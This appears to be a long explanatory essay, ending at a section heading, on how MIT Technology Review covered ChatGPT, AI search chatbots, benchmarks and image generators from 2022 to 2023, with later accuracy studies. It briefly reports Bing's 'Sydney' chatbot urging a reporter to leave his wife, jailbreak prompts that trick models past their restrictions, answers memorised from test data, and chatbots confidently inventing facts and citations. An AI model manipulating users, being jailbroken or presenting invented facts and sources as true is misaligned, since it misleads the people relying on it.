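# How MIT Technology Review covered ChatGPT and the generative AI boom, November 2022 to December 2023

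## The magazine and its first reports on ChatGPT

MIT Technology Review is a bimonthly magazine about new technology, first published in 1899 and owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in conversation, and the magazine reported on it the same day. Through the end of 2023, its writers covered the boom in generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing examples) in features, news stories and a weekly newsletter called The Algorithm. They argued that people could not trust chatbots to get facts right, that chatbots would change schools, work and art anyway, and that talk of human extinction should not distract from harms already occurring.

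MIT Technology Review promises coverage free of any influence, "including our ownership by MIT", and says it believes technology is "a powerful force for good in humanity". The two people who wrote most of its AI coverage were more sceptical than that statement might suggest. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior editor for AI, wrote the magazine's first reports on ChatGPT. He has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and used to be chief technology editor at New Scientist, according to his staff page. Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote most issues of The Algorithm in 2023, had covered AI policy for Politico. She joined the magazine in May 2022 and later left for the Financial Times, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*.

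### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next word in a text. In training, a program gives the network the beginning of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible next "token" (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the original. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this to playing a word-guessing game over and over. To write, the network picks a probable token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next one.

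OpenAI built its first model of this kind, GPT-1, in 2018, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022) puts GPT-3's training text at around 500 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

A model with only this training continues text. Give it a question and it may well produce an answer, or it may produce three more questions. OpenAI turned such a model into a chatbot by training on human feedback, which means adjusting it towards answers that people have rated highly. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the steps:

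1. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI trained the model to imitate these.
2. Trainers ranked several alternative answers to the same message. From the rankings OpenAI built a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer.
3. An algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

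Strictly, the starting point was a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an update of GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022.

None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. A false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one, which is why Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) described ChatGPT as having no yardstick for accuracy. Human ranking helps only when the rankers notice errors, and OpenAI conceded that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. As a result, the model hallucinates, meaning that it presents false statements as fact.

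OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, the reward stage had no source of truth to score against. Second, a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could have answered correctly. Third, the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, but trainers write sample answers from their own knowledge. A trainer who writes an obscure date into a sample conversation teaches a model that lacks the date to state one anyway.

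### The launch-day report

MIT Technology Review first ran Heaven's report under the headline *While everyone waits for GPT-4, OpenAI is still fixing its predecessor*. Google News listed it under that headline in the first hours of 1 December. The magazine later retitled it *ChatGPT is OpenAI's latest fix for GPT-3. It's slick but still spews nonsense*. The original headline does not contain the word ChatGPT. On launch day, the magazine treated the wait for GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, as the main news and ChatGPT as an interim fix.

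To show the effect of the repair, Heaven compared how GPT-3 and ChatGPT responded to a trick request about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. GPT-3's answer, he wrote, accepted the premise and said Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer said the question was "a bit tricky because Christopher Columbus died in 1506".

The example came from OpenAI's launch post, where the gullible answer belongs to a different model, InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. Heaven called InstructGPT a version of GPT-3, so his label was more loose than false, but the difference changes what the example can prove. If a GPT-3 without that training had fallen for the trick, a reader could credit human feedback with the improvement. InstructGPT had that training and still fell for it, so the improvement must have come from something else in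 ChatGPT's training, perhaps the added conversations. It is also a single example, chosen by the company selling the product.

Heaven's own test went less well. OpenAI gave him a live demonstration the day before the launch, with John Schulman, one of its scientists, typing the prompts. Heaven asked about diffusion models, the technique behind the image generators of the time, and ChatGPT produced several paragraphs on diffusion in chemistry. Schulman specified machine learning and got several more paragraphs on what he called "something totally different". He then tried "generative image models like DALL-E", referring to OpenAI's image generator, and ChatGPT described DALL-E as a GAN, an older and different kind of system. ChatGPT got it right after Schulman typed that he had read that DALL-E was a diffusion model.

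Heaven counted this as a success on the fourth try, though Schulman had by then included the answer in his question. The exchange illustrated Heaven's main point. He argued that pushing back on a chatbot works only if the user can spot the wrong answer, so the method "breaks down" for questions whose answers we don't already know. Schulman could correct ChatGPT about DALL-E because he worked at the company that made it. A student who asked the same first question might have accepted the answer about chemistry.

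Heaven's argument is limited because users can check some answers they didn't already know, a point Heaven did not discuss. A programmer can run the code that ChatGPT suggests, and Schulman told Heaven that he used ChatGPT to find errors in his own code. Anybody can look up a date. But the argument does establish that the user has to do the checking, and that it is hardest where the user knows least. OpenAI was working on a partial remedy, a model called WebGPT that looked things up and gave its sources, and Schulman thought ChatGPT might get that ability within months.

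Heaven gave ChatGPT too much credit when he wrote that what set it apart was that it "can admit when it doesn't know what it's talking about". His evidence was a remark by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that a user can ask "Are you sure?" and ChatGPT will answer "Okay, maybe not." In the demonstration he described, all the doubts came from Schulman. Backing down when challenged doesn't show that a model recognises its own ignorance, and a model that backs down whenever a user sounds doubtful will also drop correct answers. OpenAI's post made the smaller claim that the dialogue format lets ChatGPT "admit its mistakes". According to OpenAI's list of limitations, the model could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the user slightly reworded the question, so even a plain "I don't know" was unreliable.

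He also wrote that ChatGPT would not answer questions about events after 2021 or about individual people. His own Columbus example seems inconsistent with the second claim, which other users soon disproved. James Vincent (2022), in *OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, his launch report for the technology site The Verge, wrote only that the bot would "try to avoid" questions about specific people. He added that when the biologist Carl Bergstrom asked for a Wikipedia entry on himself, ChatGPT wrote one with several invented details. In a later Prospect column, *When AI thinks you're dead*, the columnist repeatedly asked for their own biography and kept getting degrees from Harvard or MIT that they did not have. As for recent events, Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote in a December 2022 column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had asked for a late-night comedy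 monologue. Instead of declining, ChatGPT used old news, with jokes about Donald Trump leaving the Paris climate accord.

### Where the argument came from

Heaven had made the same case about another company's model less than two weeks earlier. On 15 November, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a large language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks, lecture notes and other texts. Meta promoted it to researchers and students as a tool for summarising papers, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, tweeted that it would generate a paper "with relevant references" from a line of text. Users found that it made up papers, sometimes attributing them to real people, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, according to VentureBeat's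 *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

In MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), Heaven remarked that fiction is easy to spot when it involves alien bears, but not when the user doesn't know the subject. He later drew the same conclusion about ChatGPT. In the same article, Chirag Shah, who studies search technologies at the University of Washington, explained that language models capture patterns in strings of words and give "a false sense of intelligence".

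The Galactica report is much angrier than the ChatGPT one. Heaven called the model "a mindless bot" and Meta's promotion of it "reckless and irresponsible". He did not mention that every result carried a warning that outputs might be unreliable, which is recorded in World Culture Pictorial's collection of press reports, *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*. A letter published by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, was milder. It praised the research and the model's results in mathematical reasoning, and objected only that Meta should have weighed benefit against harm more thoroughly before opening the demo. That seems the fairer verdict on the researchers, though the letter and the magazine took similar views of the release itself.

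ChatGPT had the same fault but stayed online, probably in part because the two companies had promised different things. Meta had offered a source of scientific knowledge, and inventing references defeats that purpose. OpenAI offered a chatbot, called it a research preview and published a list of its defects.

The older precedent is *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an essay that the magazine ran in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They gave GPT-3 the openings of little stories and looked at how it continued them. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has stained trousers and a clean,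 stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis explained the first result by word patterns. They argued that GPT-3 hadn't learned anything about juice, only that stories in which somebody can't smell a drink and drinks it anyway tend to end badly.

They anticipated the reply that a better prompt gets a better answer. When they recast the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". But they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Heaven would make a similar point about ChatGPT two years later. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and "will just fake it" when the actor doesn't know something.

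The essay shows that GPT-3 could fail in these ways, but not how often. OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis research access, so Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them, and they acknowledged that the sample was small. Stephen Downes, who writes on learning and technology, replied that the errors were linguistic and that nobody had said GPT-3 completed the project of AI. He expected much more training data to fix the errors. Marcus and Davis thought more data would bring fluency but not trustworthiness. In November 2022, OpenAI still listed sensitivity to small changes of wording among ChatGPT's limitations, which supported Marcus and Davis on at least one point.

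### The same launch in other outlets

Other reporters shared Heaven's scepticism about ChatGPT's facts. Vincent wrote in The Verge that ChatGPT often presented invented information confidently, and repeated some researchers' term for such systems, "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that reproduce statistical patterns of language without understanding. Mike Pearl's *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong*, in Mashable, praised the way ChatGPT revised its answers after feedback but said flatly that it was not a good source of information. Heaven's closing advice, not to believe everything GPT-4 tells you, closely resembles Cade Metz's first caution in The New York Times, "Do not believe everything you are told."

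Vincent worked largely from examples that users had posted online, while Heaven had access to one of ChatGPT's makers, whom he watched struggle with the chatbot and could question on the spot. Heaven also went beyond reporting that the chatbot made mistakes, as others had, and explained why its most attractive feature, the back-and-forth, would not protect the people who most needed protection.

That focus left Heaven with a narrow view of what people would do with ChatGPT. Vincent listed working code, sitcom scripts and basic academic essays, and added in passing that such systems would cause big problems for schools and universities. Roose went further in his column in the NZ Herald. He found ChatGPT "ominously good" at the open-ended questions teachers set, and noted that many educators predicted the end of homework. He wondered about mass unemployment, conceded that it might all amount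 to little, and ended: "We are not ready." He also reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily barred answers from ChatGPT because incorrect or incomplete ones were flooding it. Programmers can test code, but the site's moderators evidently could not test it as fast as people could paste it in, which extends Heaven's worry beyond the single user. Roose's column was a better guide than Heaven's report to the scale of what happened in the following months, but a weaker guide to ChatGPT's central defect.

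### What the makers said in March

Heaven went back to OpenAI three months later. By then tens of millions of people had used ChatGPT, and the company had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible for the chatbot: Schulman, also a cofounder of the company; Liam Fedus, a scientist; Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy; and Jan Leike, who led the team working on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its users want.

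OpenAI's researchers had low expectations for ChatGPT. Schulman thought it would gain a following, but not "this level of mainstream popularity". Fedus knew that many general-purpose chatbots had failed, though a private trial had encouraged him. Leike said they still didn't know why it had succeeded.

They had a technical reason to be puzzled. Schulman said ChatGPT did not differ substantially from its predecessors on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, and Leike said software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Fedus said the conversational training data had a large effect. Schulman's explanation was that ChatGPT was easier to use and quicker to infer what a person wanted. If they were right, Heaven's launch-day description of ChatGPT as a fix for an old model was technically accurate but a poor guide to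 how the public would respond, because it had never used the old model.

The interviews are most informative about the decision to release ChatGPT. Schulman said that the team's biggest concern was factuality, "because the model likes to fabricate things". InstructGPT and other models were already in use, so the team required only that ChatGPT do better than those models, and "limited evaluations" suggested that it was "a bit more factual and safe". The team knew about the defect Heaven had described and judged it tolerable in a research preview. Agarwal admitted that this judgement applied only to that time, and said that even one false statement became a big issue once Google and Microsoft put such models into search.

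OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times after its release. Much of the work was aimed at preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The researchers set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to the training data. They also reviewed the worst outputs users had found. Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics, and he regretted some of the team's choices in collecting training data. None of the four described a comparable fix for hallucination, and Leike volunteered that ChatGPT "fails a lot".

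Admissions like these deserve some weight because they did not help the company's image. The reassurances deserve less, because Heaven printed no figures from the limited evaluations and cited no outside tester on whether "a bit more factual" was true. All four interviewees had also worked on ChatGPT and were looking back on a success.

Later reporting in The Atlantic, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, adds details that Leike and his colleagues left out. It supports their account of being surprised by ChatGPT's success. Staff had bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and no one guessed more than 100,000. It reached a million within five days. The reporting fits less well with their account of the preparations. Leike had told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", but according to The Atlantic, many employees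 who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not even realise that ChatGPT had launched.

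## The case that chatbots could not be trusted with facts

### Chatbots in search engines

In early February 2023, Microsoft and Google each announced a chatbot for web search. Microsoft had added a version of ChatGPT to Bing, and Google presented Bard, which it had not yet released. On the day ChatGPT launched, Heaven had worried that users can correct a chatbot only on subjects they already know. Search made this worry more pressing, because people mostly use search engines to look up what they don't know.

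Google and Microsoft both published errors in their publicity. In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Scientists spotted the mistake, and shares in Google's parent company fell by about 8%, or $100 billion. The magazine blamed the mistake for the whole fall, but AP reported that a Google event in Paris had also left investors unimpressed. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing included a made-up summary of financial reports, but it drew less scrutiny at first.

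Heikkilä made the general case on 14 February in MIT Technology Review's *Why You Should Not Trust AI Search Engines* (2023). She wrote that the failures surprised "precisely no one who has been paying attention to AI language models". She argued that language models are excellent at predicting the next word but have no knowledge of what a sentence means, so combining them with search is "incredibly dangerous". Baiocchi, a reference librarian, quoted this central passage in *AI Article* (2023), which recommended Heikkilä's piece to colleagues in Oregon. *The Download* (2023), the magazine's daily newsletter, added that the models were "simply not ready to be used like this at this scale".

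How dangerous a chatbot is depends on how often it is wrong and whether its users notice. Having no knowledge of meaning is not enough to make it dangerous, since a pocket calculator doesn't know what its numbers mean either, and people rightly trust it.

Heaven took up the second point in MIT Technology Review's *The ChatGPT-fueled battle for search is bigger than Microsoft or Google*. Mike Tung, who runs the web data company Diffbot, told him that false statements from language models were less noteworthy than "how good they are at turning off people's critical reasoning abilities". Chirag Shah, the search researcher whom Heaven had consulted about Galactica, pointed out that Microsoft was selling the new Bing as a way to save time while another of its projects, Search Coach, taught students to slow down and judge their sources. On Bing's welcome page, reproduced in The Verge's *Microsoft’s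 new chatbot tells you right away that fact-checking is YOUR responsibility*, Microsoft warned of mistakes and told users to check the facts, which would take up much of the time that Bing was supposed to save.

### Sydney

Bing soon drew attention for its conversations as well as its factual errors. Kevin Roose of The New York Times published the transcript of a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other reporters questioned the chatbot about itself. AP reported that Bing "disclosed" the existence of a chatbot called Sydney, then "denied it" and finally "admitted" that Sydney was an internal code name, wording that implied the chatbot was knowingly hiding something. Better information came from Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, who told the agency that Sydney was an early prototype Microsoft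 had tried out in India and other smaller markets, and that the company had not had time to erase it from the system before the launch.

Heaven's article on the search companies covered all this in one sentence, which said that social media was full of screenshots of the chatbot "going off the rails" as people found ways to elicit nonsensical or offensive responses. He quoted none of those responses. He saw the episode as one more sign that connecting a language model to a search engine did not make the model reliable.

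His restraint makes sense because the models generate likely continuations of text, and after an hour of questions about secret wishes, a confession is a likely one. The transcript is therefore poor evidence that Bing had feelings, and retelling the confession at length encourages readers to think it did.

But the transcripts did contain news that Heaven's sentence left out. Microsoft evidently had not anticipated how the product it had released to the public would behave in long conversations. That is a different failure from getting a date wrong, and readers learned more about it from Roose than from the magazine.

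### Fifteen answers about the news

Screenshots are a bad guide to how often a chatbot errs, because people post the worst ones. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism at Northwestern University, tried to get a better estimate by fact-checking 15 of Bing's answers to questions about the news. Roblog's *Can We Trust Search Engines with Generative AI?* (2023) quoted his finding that 7 of them, or 47%, contained inaccuracies. Willison singled out one answer in which Bing dated a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February instead of 3 February.

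Fifteen answers are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of Bing's answers about news, the true share with errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. They also came from one researcher's questions in the first days of a new product. Recent news is a hard test because reports are sparse and often conflict. Diakopoulos counted answers with at least one inaccuracy, so a long answer with one wrong date would count the same as a wholly false one.

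The sample is still large enough to show that such errors were not rare. If only one answer in ten had contained an error, a random set of 15 would include seven or more with errors only about once in 3,000 tries.

Diakopoulos also noticed that several answers cited a news outlet for a sentence that the outlet's page did not support. Some of those sentences were true and some false, but the link gave all of them what he called "unwarranted credibility". A larger audit, Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), soon reported that half of the responses from such search engines lacked supportive citations and that a quarter of the citations were irrelevant.

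### GPT-4 and what OpenAI withheld

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, the model that the magazine had been waiting for when it first reported on ChatGPT. Heaven spoke to its makers an hour later for *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023). He reported that GPT-4 could respond to images as well as text, and that it solved small puzzles that had defeated ChatGPT, such as summarising a passage in words that all begin with the same letter. It ranked in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, while ChatGPT had ranked in the 10th. OpenAI also said GPT-4 was 60% less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up. Heaven concluded that the company had improved the technology but "not fixed it by a long shot".

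OpenAI would not tell him how it had made GPT-4. It had published the size of earlier models (1.5 billion adjustable numbers for GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3), but this time it withheld the size, the training data, the computing power used and the training techniques. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, explained, "It's pretty competitive out there." Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face, an AI company that shares its models openly, said OpenAI's scientific communication now resembled "press releases for products". Wolf was working on a competing model, but his complaint is easy to verify.

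Sutskever's reason is an ordinary commercial one. Outsiders could still test GPT-4 by asking it questions, but the secrecy kept them from checking OpenAI's explanation of its results. A 60% reduction in invented answers could mean a drop from 40% to 16% of answers to the company's test questions, or from 5% to 2%. Those are very different products, and a reader who has only the ratio can't tell which one OpenAI was selling. Similarly, the exam results are impressive if GPT-4 worked out the answers but much less so if it had seen the questions in training, and only OpenAI knew what was in the training data.

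Secrecy had already misled people about which model they were using. On the day GPT-4 was announced, Microsoft confirmed that it had built Bing's chatbot on a version of the model. In February, Heaven had described the chatbot as a version of ChatGPT, and Diakopoulos's 15 answers had come from it. Microsoft may have used an early, less polished version of GPT-4, and some of the errors may have come from the search results. Still, the public first used GPT-4 through Bing in February, and nobody outside the companies could take that into account when judging the chatbot.

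### What an exam score measures

At the end of August, Heaven wrote about the exams again in *Large language models aren't people* (2023). He asked psychologists and computer scientists what such scores mean.

Heaven's sources argued that exam results are weaker evidence of ability in a language model than in a person. When a law student passes the bar exam by answering a few hundred questions, the examiners infer that the student could answer many others and do related things the exam doesn't cover. This inference is reasonable for people, because nobody can memorise millions of pages and someone with one of these skills usually has the others. According to the sources, neither reason applies to a language model.

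Memorization is the simpler problem. Many exam papers are online with their answers, so a model may have trained on them. OpenAI said it had checked that its test questions did not appear in GPT-4's training data, and for a medical exam it used questions from behind a paywall. But such a check could miss near copies with different wording. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten from after. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be chance. Unless the later problems happened to be much harder, GPT-4 had memorized the answers to the earlier ones.

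The other problem is brittleness, which means that a model may pass a test but fail a slight variation of it. Researchers at Microsoft had praised GPT-4's plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave GPT-4 the same task with a marshmallow, some pudding, a toothpick and a full glass of water, and it proposed balancing the glass on the marshmallow. Michal Kosinski of Stanford had reported that GPT-3 could work out what another person believes. In his story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence about what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman of Harvard then changed the story so that the bag was transparent or Sam could not read. GPT-3 got her beliefs wrong whenever the changed story required a few more steps of reasoning.

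These cases show that a high score is ambiguous, but they don't show that the ability is missing. Heaven's article also included good evidence for the ability. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, converted a type of visual IQ puzzle into sequences of numbers, a format he had invented, so GPT-3 could not have seen it before. GPT-3 outscored undergraduates on some of his tests. Mitchell called the study well done but objected that numbers remove the visual part of the puzzle, which makes it easier for a program. Even so, Webb's result is hard to explain as memorised answers. Webb's own view was mixed, because GPT-3 failed a problem about moving gumballs between bowls that children solve easily.

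Test designers have since adopted some of the remedies. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems, including from Codeforces, so that models can't have trained on them. Others have been slower to change. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks and found many unreliable or misleading, according to Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*.

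### The search companies' reply

The companies building search chatbots did not dispute that language models invent things. Angela Hoover, who ran a search start-up called Andi, told Heaven that "they just make stuff up" and that a language model on its own was "absolutely not enough". She and her competitors believed the remedy was to have the model summarise relevant pages found by a search engine instead of writing from memory. The model adds links so that users can check the summary, and the company uses reports of bad answers from users to improve the product. After a year of such feedback, Hoover said, Andi's chatbot would sometimes preface an answer with a statement that it wasn't sure.

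Heaven called these tactics "far from foolproof", and at the time he was right. He also reported the companies' argument that people wanted the product anyway. Perplexity, another start-up, said that about a million people had tried its chatbot in two months. Richard Socher of You.com thought it was hopeless to "fight against convenience".

Socher was right about demand. The British consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025 and found that about half of those who used AI search, and two thirds of frequent users, trusted its information to a great or reasonable extent. One in five always or often relied on it for medical advice. These findings support the companies, since people who use a tool often have presumably found it helpful. They also support Tung, since frequent use may have made people less careful. Distinguishing between these explanations would also require measuring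 the accuracy of AI search results.

### Accuracy since 2023

For a while, test results supported the magazine's position. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly and rarely expressed doubt. That October, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, most often with sources, and 20% had factual inaccuracies. The 20% figure is more comparable to Diakopoulos's 47% and is less than half as high, though the two studies used different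 questions and standards.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports to six chatbots over two weeks in February. Four of the six got more than 90% right, led by Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 85%. The multiple-choice format helped, and scores fell by 16 to 17% on average in a follow-up test without the options. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, because the chatbots tended to cite English-language pages that reported different details. Even allowing for these lower scores, the chatbots did much better than Bing had in 2023.

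Much of the models' accuracy came from search, and it fell to between 51% and 61% when the researchers switched search off. With search on, most errors came from finding the wrong page or no relevant page. When the models had the right page, they nearly always extracted the right answer. Heikkilä had warned against combining language models with search, but here the combination made the models more accurate. Her warning holds up better for citations, which still mislead. A May 2026 study, which Popular Science described, found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the results from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results.

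A model that copies correctly from an accurate page hasn't necessarily learned to tell fact from fiction. The strongest form of the launch-day argument was that no training could teach a model to do that. A fair test has to examine how a model responds to questions it can't answer. Ordinary exams are unsuitable because a blank answer earns no marks, so guessing can only raise the score.

The testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out every question that the model got right. Of the rest, it counts the share to which the model gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

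hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

In November 2026, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. A model that gets 65 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 59% therefore gives about 21 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 14. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it almost never guessed.

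A model could get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer anything, so the company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Argon's larger sibling, Gemini 4 Carbon, led that ranking with 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it got 22% wrong. Leaked questions probably don't explain these scores, because models did no better on the questions that Artificial Analysis had published than on those it kept private.

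Carbon's result is strong evidence against the launch-day argument in its absolute form. If a model declined questions at random, it would lose right answers and wrong ones in the same proportion. Carbon gave about one wrong answer for every thirteen right ones, so it must have been declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that a more cautious model would also decline questions it could answer. That cost may be smaller than it expected. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. (The later 59% comes from a revised set of questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model got worse.)

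A narrower claim still holds. Training can teach a model to recognise many of the gaps in its knowledge, but the model does this by comparing a question with what it absorbed in training, so the comparison won't flag a falsehood it absorbed there. Companies also differ in how much priority they give to caution. Leading models from the same autumn had rates of 4% and 59%, and users can't tell from the tone of an answer which kind of model wrote it.

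Trick questions like the one about Columbus also remain a weakness, at least when the trick is subtle. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread and that fact-checkers had already examined. Suzgun and colleagues instead changed a detail of a real news event so that the question contained a false assumption. Models that scored 88% to 96% on the unaltered questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. People who misremember a news story ask questions like these without knowing it, so they have no reason to check that part of the answer.

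## The case that generative AI would change schools, work and art

MIT Technology Review's writers were more hopeful about generative AI where facts mattered less, as in making images. A picture of a corgi made of pizza, for example, doesn't have to be accurate in the way a date given by a chatbot does. They had been covering image generation since before ChatGPT came out.

### The boom before ChatGPT

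Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, reached the public in 2022. Heaven described how this happened in *Generative AI is changing everything* (2022), a mid-December essay in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April. Google announced two generators in May but released neither. Midjourney, a generator for artists, came next, and in August the British start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion free for anyone to run on their own computer. OpenAI signed up a million users in two and a half months, and Stability AI's paid service passed a million in less than half that time. By October, Google and Meta were showing models that made short videos.

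Heaven asked in the full title of his essay what would be left "when the hype is gone". He answered that nobody knew, but that the technology would give "creative superpowers to everybody". He predicted that some artists would lose work and others would find new opportunities. Most new tools have had both effects, so this forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

The artists Heaven interviewed were more specific. Don Allen Stevenson III, who had worked at studios such as DreamWorks, went through "an existential crisis" in his first month with DALL-E and then looked for ways to use it. Paul Trillo, a video artist, expected faster brainstorming for visual effects. "I don't think it's the death of anything," he said, and he thought it would mean no more work on nights and weekends. That depends on studios letting artists keep the time they save, rather than giving them more work or hiring fewer of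 them.

### Copied styles and Lensa's avatars

*This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022) had already profiled Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator of fantasy games who had not chosen to take part in the boom. Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts, had recorded his name in about 93,000 prompts, compared with about 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso and Michelangelo.

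Rutkowski owed this popularity partly to having put many high-quality pictures online with English descriptions for people with visual impairments. Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so the descriptions helped the model connect his name with his style.

One of the artists' two objections was about consent. Stability AI had trained its model on LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the internet, and artists could neither opt in nor have their work removed. One artist's manager asked Stability AI to remove the artist's work and got no answer. The company's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, referred artists to LAION, the German nonprofit that had assembled the collection. Gill Dennis, a lawyer, said such scraping could infringe copyright in the UK, where the exception she described covered only noncommercial uses. American precedents looked more favorable to the companies.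 However, one that the magazine cited, a scraping case LinkedIn lost, concerned a computer-crime law and has little bearing on copyright.

Rutkowski's own complaint was that searching for his name turned up pictures he hadn't made, and he feared that within a year nobody would be able to find his real work. Consent to training would not fully solve this problem. He later joined other artists in asking Stability AI to remove their work. Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, in Futurism, reports that a user responded by building a generator for his style. Once a company has given a model away, it can't stop other people from adding an artist back.

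In December 2022, Heikkilä tried Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into flattering portraits. The app may have shown her male colleagues and friends as astronauts, but of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. A colleague with Chinese heritage got similar results, while a white female colleague got far fewer nudes. When Heikkilä told the app she was a man, many of the avatars wore clothes, sometimes a white coat, though she still got some female nudes.

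A few colleagues' avatars can't show how often Lensa did this, but Heikkilä also had evidence about the cause. She had found in September that searching the training images for "Asian" returned almost exclusively pornography. Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, blamed the internet, and said that neither it nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". But a Stability AI spokesperson said that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed such images, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it. If so, Prisma was responsible for releasing the app without the filter, even though the bias may have come from the data.

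In the next day's issue of The Algorithm (MIT Technology Review, 2022), Heikkilä also reported a longer-term worry. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI at the University of Washington, feared that biased pictures would spread online and become training data for later models.

### Heaven's defence of chatbots in schools

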